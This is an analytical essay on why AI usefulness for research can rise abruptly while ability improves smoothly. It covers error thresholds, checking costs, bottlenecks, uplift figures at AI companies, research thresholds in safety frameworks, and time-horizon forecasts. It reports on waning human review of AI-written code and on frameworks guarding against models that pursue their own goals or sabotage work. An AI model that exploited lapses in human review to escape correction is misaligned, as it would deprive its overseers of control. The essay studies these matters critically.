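An AI system's ability can improve steadily while its usefulness stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Ability is how often or how well the system does a task. Usefulness is how much better off people are for having the system, which also depends on what they could do without it and how much work it leaves them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which people expect a system to become good for something new. The EurekaBench scores don't show whether the agents that did worse than scientists are just short of such a threshold or far below it.

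### Passing the people available

On the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten described the simplest way usefulness could jump. In his model, people make mistakes at a constant rate while an AI system's error rate falls exponentially. While the system makes more mistakes than people do, nobody has a reason to use it. Once it makes fewer, its value rises steeply, then levels off because few errors remain.

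Suppose people get 10% of decisions wrong, the system's error rate halves every year, a right answer is worth £100, and a wrong answer is worth nothing.

| Year | System's error rate | Value per decision, using whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | £90 |
| 2 | 20% | £90 |
| 3 | 10% | £90 |
| 4 | 5% | £95 |
| 5 | 2.5% | £97.50 |
| 6 | 1.25% | £98.75 |

The system's error rate falls by 30 percentage points in the first two years without helping anyone. The next five-point drop brings half of all the benefit the system will ever provide.

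Felten is sceptical of runaway AI progress, and his model leaves little room for improvement because people already get most decisions right. He accepts that getting better at one task may help with others. There is much more room for improvement on open problems, which no one has solved yet.

The model leaves out price and differences in human skill from place to place. A clinic with no eye specialist gains from a system that is worse than a specialist but better than its own staff, so it crosses the threshold earlier than a teaching hospital. A system can also help as a second opinion before it outperforms anyone. If a person is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, a system is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer only 2% of the time. But they disagree on 26% of the questions, which somebody then has to review.

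### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours. An AI system attempts it and is right with probability p. The person spends c hours checking the attempt, and does the whole task by hand if it is wrong. The expected time is then

c + (1 − p) × 10 hours,

which is less than 10 only if p is greater than c/10.

| Chance that the attempt is right | Expected time if checking takes 2 hours | Expected time if checking takes 8 hours |
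|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 hours | 17 hours |
| 20% | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| 50% | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 99% | 2.1 hours | 8.1 hours |

If a problem takes ten hours to solve without AI and an AI's answer takes two hours to check, using the AI saves time once it is right more than 20% of the time. If checking takes eight hours, the AI has to be right more than 80% of the time. A system that improves from 10% to 80% therefore starts to save a lot of time in the first case but still saves none in the second. Machine-checked proofs take almost no time to check, so even a system that usually fails to produce one is worth using.

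Checking also limits the gain. With two hours of checking, even a perfect system makes the person at most five times as fast. To gain more, the person has to stop checking and accept the errors that get through. If each of those takes 210 hours to fix, unchecked errors at 99% reliability add an average of 2.1 hours per task, the same as checking would. At 99.9%, they add 0.21 hours, and the person is about 48 times as fast as someone working by hand. An improvement of less than one percentage point has multiplied the gain by ten. If an error takes a hundred times as long to fix, skipping the checks saves time only above about 99.99% reliability.

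The person also has to know that the system is this reliable. It takes about 3,000 correct attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. At two hours each, checking them would take 6,000 hours. A system could therefore pass the threshold long before anyone could justify relying on it.

Software companies have started to drop checks anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company, whose chief technology officer had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes a developer proposes to add to a product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because it compares AI users with colleagues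 in the same month whose use of AI didn't change.

Pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers rose only by half, so each had twice as many to read. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. The company's gain therefore came from both less human checking and better code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

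The same thing seems to be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical review rate was about eight points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. But for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

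### Long chains of steps

Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is the reliability of one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but the agent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding at a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row.

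The last column resembles METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the horizon for software tasks was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. If errors occur at a constant rate, the chance that a model with horizon h finishes a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Under this assumption, the chance of finishing an eight-hour task rose from 2.5% in early 2025 to 63% in early 2026.

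With a 12-hour horizon, an AI has only a 10% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, or a week's work. Anthropic says horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. Three more doublings would raise the chance to 75%, so even this jump would take about a year.

Better planning can also reduce the number of steps. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, by the software engineer Steve Newman, illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. You can sum the infinite series of the fly's ever shorter trips, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Newman argues that on large projects a more able worker both finds a shorter plan and carries out each step better, so a small increase in ability can make an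 impossible task straightforward. In the table's terms, cutting a task from 200 steps to 50 and raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of success from 13% to 95%.

People and agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the assumption that one error ruins everything is too harsh. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors raises its per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9%, so learning to repair errors could produce a jump in usefulness even if the agent makes just as many of them. Repairing only 26% of errors, the rate at which Krishnan and Jablonka's chemistry agents responded to contrary evidence, would raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 48%.

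### Bottlenecks

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that when part of a calculation is sped up, the remaining part limits the overall gain. If AI does a fraction f of some work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half of the work therefore makes it at most twice as fast, automating 90% at most 10 times, and automating 99% at most 100 times. The last few percentage points add far more speed than the first fifty. If the AI does its 90% ten times as fast as people rather than instantly, the whole job goes only 5.3 times as fast.

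The economist Michael Kremer described a similar effect on quality in 1993. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The simplest version multiplies together the quality of every task involved in making a product to get the product's value, as in Shockley's model of publishing.

Suppose a project's value is the product of the quality of its ten tasks, and AI could raise the quality of the last one from 50% to 95%. If the other nine are each at 70%, their product is about 4%, so the improvement adds less than two points to the project's value. If the other nine are perfect, the same improvement adds 45 points, about 25 times as much. So steady progress on nine tasks can produce few results until the tenth improves.

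Software development shows how strong such bottlenecks can be. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

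Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate a low elasticity, 0.25, between AI output and the human effort that follows it. If the two inputs have equal weight in the standard formula, tripling the AI's output raises the total by about 24%, and making it infinite raises the total by only 26%. After the tripling, better coding would therefore add almost nothing to the total, while a system that could take over the human part would add a great deal.

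The final bottleneck may be users. New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. It is unclear from the data whether the additional apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet.

### Why change could still be gradual

Each of these mechanisms applies to one task or project at a time, and tasks differ in length, in how hard they are to check and in how good the available people are at them. If ten unrelated jobs each cross a threshold in a different year, the total benefit rises by roughly a tenth of its final level each year instead of jumping. Newman expects AI to advance through a series of tasks in this way over years, if not decades, even though a single generation of models may go from incompetent to highly competent at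 one of them.

There is some evidence of such a spread. In Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks and was proficient at large parts of some jobs, such as data entry. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance.

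Even if AI becomes able to do different research tasks at different times, research could still change fairly suddenly, because the tasks in a research project are more like stages of one job than unrelated jobs. If a project has ten equal stages, Amdahl's law implies that automating the first five only doubles its speed, while automating the next four makes it ten times as fast as it was originally.

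Some apparent jumps come from how tests are scored. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly above a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules had created many of these jumps. In arithmetic, for example, a model got credit only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time has a 3% chance of getting a five-digit answer right, compared with 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, much of the apparent jump became steady improvement.

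All-or-nothing scores are a poor guide to whether a model's ability has jumped, but they may measure usefulness better than partial credit does. Somebody who needs a sum for an invoice gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five. The emergence dispute was about ability, so its outcome doesn't rule out jumps in what people can do with a model.

People may take months to make use of a new model, even if it is suddenly much better. Data from He and colleagues cover the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered large advances. They couldn't link the rise in output to either release, because an invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept increasing with use, to roughly double after nine months. A change that takes nine months at one company would look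 even smoother across an industry where companies start at different times.

### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies are probably the best place to look for a jump, because their staff use the strongest models first and know them well. The relevant measure is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up or improves human work. Estimates of uplift at Anthropic vary greatly. The figures below come from Anthropic and from an investigation by METR, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

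| What the figure measures | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrites it | April 2026 | 52 times |
| Staff's average estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Median research employee's estimate of their own output | March 2026 | 4 times |
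| Pace of improvement in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier trend | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

The largest figure is for a single well-defined task and the smallest is for the whole process of building better models, as Amdahl's law would suggest. If staff were 12 times as productive and progress was 1.9 times as fast, their work would originally have made up only about half of the process. The rest would have been things AI hadn't sped up, such as waiting for training runs. Anthropic also mentions Amdahl's law and says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

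Some of the large figures are also exaggerated. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, and it originally took half of researchers' time, they could usefully write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore implies that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the code has little value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues similarly that the staff estimates should allow for low-value tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI.

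Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March.

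The 26-fold rise in half a year may not mark a real threshold, because the index has the same problem as the arithmetic tests. It counts work that moves from just below AL4 to just above it as much as work that leaps from AL0. The effect on speed should also be modest, since Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of only 1.35 times even if the 26% took no time at all. But some of the acceleration may come from tasks that Claude doesn't lead, because AI already collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work.

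Before METR published its investigation, Anthropic had estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times as fast in the one for a later Haiku model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate, published on 5 November, is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

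The doubling is far from established. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the scores come mostly from tasks that are easy to verify. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

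If the estimate is roughly right, AI had a large effect on research well before it could do the research alone. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking that possibility in a risk report. By Amdahl's law, automating half of a process can double its speed, so research can accelerate before it is fully automated.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Anthropic's doubling in speed doesn't meet that definition by itself, because the company's other inputs didn't stay fixed.

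Self-sustaining acceleration has a true threshold. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let E be the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when A rises by 1%, counting both the direct effect and the effect of better AI researchers. The proportional growth rate of A then varies as A^(E − 1). If E is 0.9, a tenfold improvement in algorithms lowers this growth rate by 21%, because the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs AI's improvement at finding them. If E is 1.1, the same improvement raises the growth rate by 26%. Even a small, smooth increase in E can therefore make progress accelerate instead of slowing down, if it takes E from below 1 to above 1.

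Cunningham and colleagues estimate where AI research stands using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect since coding agents appeared at 9%, based on uplift reported among AI engineers, and they think it is rising. Such reports may overstate the uplift, and METR considered the recent staff polls at Anthropic very weak evidence. The calculation also dates from September, before METR published its findings.

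Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose computing requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to zero, the total cost only halves, and progress stalls until something improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief burst of progress a growth spurt. Similarly, a process that already uses its hardware at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

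They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, than in designing new architectures, where testing an idea may require an expensive training run. AI could also get rapidly better at improving algorithms and other easily verified work, but not at the broader tasks that raise economic output. METR's estimate can't rule this out, because the scores behind it come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

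## Thresholds that have been proposed

### Terence Tao's graduate student

In September 2024 Terence Tao gave OpenAI's new o1 model a hard problem in complex analysis. With a lot of hints it reached a correct, well-written solution, but it made some serious mistakes and did not come up with the key ideas. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024), and said earlier models had been more like an incompetent one. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement, together with tools such as proof assistants, might produce the equivalent of a competent graduate student, at which point the model could be significantly useful in research.

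The comparison spread quickly, and Tao soon qualified it. He called o1 a "static simulation" of a student and apologised for implying that real students could be ranked by a single level of competence. Helping with someone else's project is a minor part of graduate study, he wrote, and a student who is bad at it may be creative, curious or hard-working and end up the better mathematician. Students also improve over several years, while a given model does not. In an October 2024 interview with The Atlantic, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he explained that he had been judging o1 only as a research assistant.

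By March 2026 Tao thought that models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, because AI "saves more time than it wastes". According to OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* (2026), OpenAI's own account of his talk, he uses AI to search the literature, write code, make plots and test whether an approach is worth pursuing. AI has made the references in his papers more complete, and he tries "crazier things" because he can now find out more easily that an idea fails. He still regards the models as assistants rather than peers, and finds them less helpful for deep original ideas.

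So models became useful to Tao while still weak at what o1 had lacked. His later verdict marks the break-even point at which AI saves more work than checking its output creates. It doesn't establish that models had reached the level of a competent student. This is also one mathematician's judgment, based on his own work, and he chooses which tasks to give AI. Someone who chose less carefully might still lose time.

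### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees five levels of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the short definitions from a document Bloomberg reproduced, and PYMNTS summarises Bloomberg's fuller descriptions.

| Level | Short definition | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Conversational language | Can converse with people |
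| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can act for a user for several days |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can develop innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

OpenAI's leaders wrote the levels and decide which one its systems have reached. Quartz reported that they could change the levels in response to feedback from employees, investors and the board. In July 2024, they placed OpenAI at level 1, "on the cusp" of level 2.

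Whether AI has reached level 4 depends on how the level is worded. A model that finds a forgotten paper has aided invention, and GPT-5 was doing that by October 2025. Developing an innovation is a stricter requirement, but the gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed in early 2026 arguably meets it for theoretical physics, as the Navier–Stokes proof does for mathematics. The case is weaker in chemistry, where people had to fix most of the reactions that Google DeepMind's system planned. Level 5 seems further off, since OpenAI's staff still had to direct the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

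Axios suspected that AI companies were just replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI. The evidence on Level 2 supports this suspicion. In September 2024, o1 beat recruited PhDs on GPQA Diamond, but Tao found it mediocre that same month. The published descriptions don't tie any action to reaching a level, so disputes about a level have few consequences.

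### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

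OpenAI also published figures on how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures how long agents ran rather than what they achieved. An agent running around the clock runs for three eight-hour workdays every day, so 3.1 is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running continuously.

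The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer.

OpenAI's claim is probably true, largely because the definition is easy to satisfy. It includes no success rate and no limit on how much direction a person may give. A system that completed three-day tasks one time in ten, with frequent help, would qualify. The announcement didn't trigger any new safeguard, and people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

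OpenAI describes the automated researcher planned for 2028 as one that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Kahn adds that it could set its own research questions. That would be a much harder test, because high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August 2026. OpenAI's description doesn't include this ability, so the company could announce success in 2028 with people still choosing the questions.

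### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, needed definitions precise enough to put into a mathematical model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Three of its milestones concern AI research:

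- An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. With all the human coders gone, the project would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The system may use at most 5% of the project's computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also replace the researchers. Its taste is worth as much to the project as that of the human researchers would be if each were as skilled as the best of them. It gets another 1% of the computing power for this.
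- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median one, by a factor of two.

The limits on computing power matter because AI research also needs chips for experiments. If a system could do all the coding only by using every chip the project had, research would stop.

The factor of two in the last definition needs a scale. The group uses standard deviations above the median researcher, so if s is a researcher's or a system's position on that scale,

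s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median)).

The median is at zero, so the AI has to be three times as far above it as the best researcher. If the best researcher is one in 100, or 2.33 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 7 standard deviations above it. In a human population that would be about one researcher in 700 billion, far more people than have ever lived. The group suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths.

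Further milestones extend the comparison from AI research to nearly all cognitive work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a previous version of the forecast, used a "superhuman coder" as its main coding milestone. That system had to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The automated coder has a weaker efficiency requirement, so it should arrive earlier.

Nobody is responsible for deciding when AI reaches these milestones, and a direct test would be impractical because a company would have to remove all its coders and compare its progress with that of a similar company whose coders had stopped using AI. Indirect evidence suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an automated coder in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents still needed frequent help, and people were involved in all of Anthropic's AI research.

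### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy for what the company will do when its models reach certain capabilities. All three include thresholds for AI research. Unlike the other proposals, these thresholds are supposed to change what a company does.

Anthropic has moved from measuring what models can do to measuring the effect they have. In March 2025 it set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and a higher one at dramatically accelerating AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.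 It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so it produced one for Opus 4.6 without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The threshold is now AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall. By this definition, AI that makes staff feel four times as productive doesn't meet the threshold if models still improve at the old rate.

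The evidence is too imprecise to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in those months was already faster than the 2018–2024 average, Anthropic may be well past double that average. But the true speed-up could be well below twofold, and AI probably caused only part of it. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR roughly estimates, AI alone made it 1.8 times as fast.

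OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stated standard of security. A model reaches "Critical" in either of two ways:

1. It is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
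2. It brings about an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months.

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of its leaders recommends what to do, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. In its post about the research intern, OpenAI doesn't say whether it has reached High, though an intern for every researcher comes close to the definition.

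The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of improvement or "several months". It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside evaluator had examined.

The same framework's cybersecurity threshold redirected OpenAI's research for a while but barely reduced it. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and allowed it to run only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

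Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the 2025 versions, one level for AI research was AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Another was a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The company tests models for early warning signs, and for AI research it may also use evidence of how much its own work has sped up. A model that reaches one of these levels needs stronger security. It also needs a written safety case before the company releases it or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but development can continue. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

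The same criticism applies to OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share it. In September 2026 he called for these frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

### How the proposals compare

| Threshold | Can outsiders observe it? | States a success rate? | Human comparison group | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
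| Tao's competent student | Yes, by trying the model | No | Graduate students | Ability |
| Tao's "saves more time than it wastes" | Partly, by timing their own work | No | None | Effect |
| OpenAI's innovators | Partly, from published results | No | None | Ability |
| OpenAI's research intern | No | No | A skilled researcher, to set task length | Ability |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | No | No | None | Ability |
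| Automated coder | No | No | A project's coders, without AI | Ability, defined by a hypothetical effect |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | No | The project's best researcher | Ability, defined by a hypothetical effect |
| Anthropic's doubling | Partly, from benchmark scores | No | None; the pace of 2018–2024 | Effect |
| OpenAI's High | No | No | A mid-career research engineer | Effect |
| OpenAI's Critical | Partly, from the pace of releases | No | None; the pace of 2024 | Either |
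| Google DeepMind's levels of 2025 | Partly | No | Any Google team improving AI, for automation | One of each |

None of the proposals includes a required success rate. This is a serious omission for those that measure ability, since an agent that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time can both "carry out" a task but need very different amounts of supervision. It matters less for those that measure the effect on research. If a model fails so often that people lose time correcting it, research won't speed up, and the model won't meet the threshold.

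The human comparison groups also differ more than their names suggest. "Intern", "mid-career engineer" and "best researcher" are on one career ladder, but the definition of "intern" uses a skilled researcher only to measure how long tasks take, and doesn't compare the system with actual interns.

### Benchmark scores as thresholds

No benchmark score seems to have marked the point at which AI became useful for research. Tao didn't call models ready until 18 months after o1 outscored the experts on GPQA Diamond, and scores on the test kept rising in between.

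An early version of Anthropic's policy used "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" as a checkpoint for how well models could work alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks, yet Anthropic judged that it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Completing isolated tasks of a given length is evidently easier than doing the job they are part of.

The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. This has clear advantages over OpenAI's wording because it specifies a number, a success rate and an outside judge. But nobody knows what a two-month horizon would mean for AI research. Kokotajlo isn't sure whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or a hundred years. He also worries that METR will have to stop measuring, because building longer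 tasks and timing people on them costs far more.

Test scores are more useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold than for confirming it. If an agent can't complete a one-hour programming task, it can't replace a software team. Google DeepMind uses test results partly in this way, as an alert that a model may be nearing a threshold and needs a fuller assessment. Once models do well on the tests, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6, the scores can no longer rule much out.

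### Thresholds defined by effects

The alternative is to define a threshold by what would happen in the world. Ajeya Cotra argues for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She says phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people, so two people can agree that AGI exists and still expect completely different futures. Her own milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning that if every human suddenly died, the AI systems and their robots could maintain the power plants and chip factories they depend on and keep copying themselves indefinitely. People who disagree about when that will happen are disagreeing about AI rather than about the meaning of a term.

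A milestone like this depends on how widely people deploy AI as well as on what it can do. Cotra counts that as an advantage, since she expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can. It is also an advantage when measuring scientific usefulness, because an effect such as faster research already reflects the effort of checking and the bottlenecks that a test of ability leaves out.

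Effects are harder to attribute to a cause, though. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. Even Cotra's milestone could be hard to recognize, because she expects a period in which a few people still work at various points in the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AI systems could manage without them.

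The main drawback of these thresholds is delay. Anthropic's requires two years of progress in one, so even if the pace doubled overnight, it would take a year to be sure. By then AI would be a year ahead of where it would have been. OpenAI's test of pace is worse in this respect. Six months at five times the old pace would produce two and a half years of progress, and seven months would produce about three years, which is the essay's estimate. A company that stayed at four times the old pace for two years would make eight years of progress without meeting the test. OpenAI would then have to rely on recognising a superhuman research scientist, a term it doesn't define.

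How much the delay matters depends on the purpose. A laboratory that learns a year late that AI would have saved it time loses a year of savings, but a safety rule that triggers a year late may fail to prevent the harm it was written for. For safety rules, a developer therefore needs earlier warnings, even if some are false alarms.

Kokotajlo would like a rigorous study, repeated every six months, of how much AI speeds up coding, so that forecasters could see the trend before it reached a threshold such as tenfold. This would still measure AI's effect, but on one part of the research process, where changes show up sooner than in the overall pace of progress. Nobody had such a series when he suggested it in December 2025.

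## Forecasts of when the thresholds would be crossed

Nobody has agreed on how to tell when AI becomes a competent research colleague, so forecasters usually predict something measurable, such as the length of task a model can finish or a mathematical institute's verdict on a proof. A forecaster can predict these correctly and still know little about when AI will be useful in research.

### Extending METR's trend

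Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model finishes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Skilled people do the tasks first, so that METR knows how long each one takes. METR then runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

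1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which come from the point where the same curve passes through 80%.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84, and the curve gives the model a 91% chance of finishing a one-hour task, 32% for a 40-hour task and 12% for a task that takes a working month of 167 hours. The last figure is very uncertain because METR's tasks are much shorter than a month. If the model made errors at a constant rate instead, its chance of finishing the month-long task would be under 0.1%.

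Going from 16 hours to 167 requires log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and the starting point depends on how reliable the model has to be.

| Required success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months per doubling | At seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
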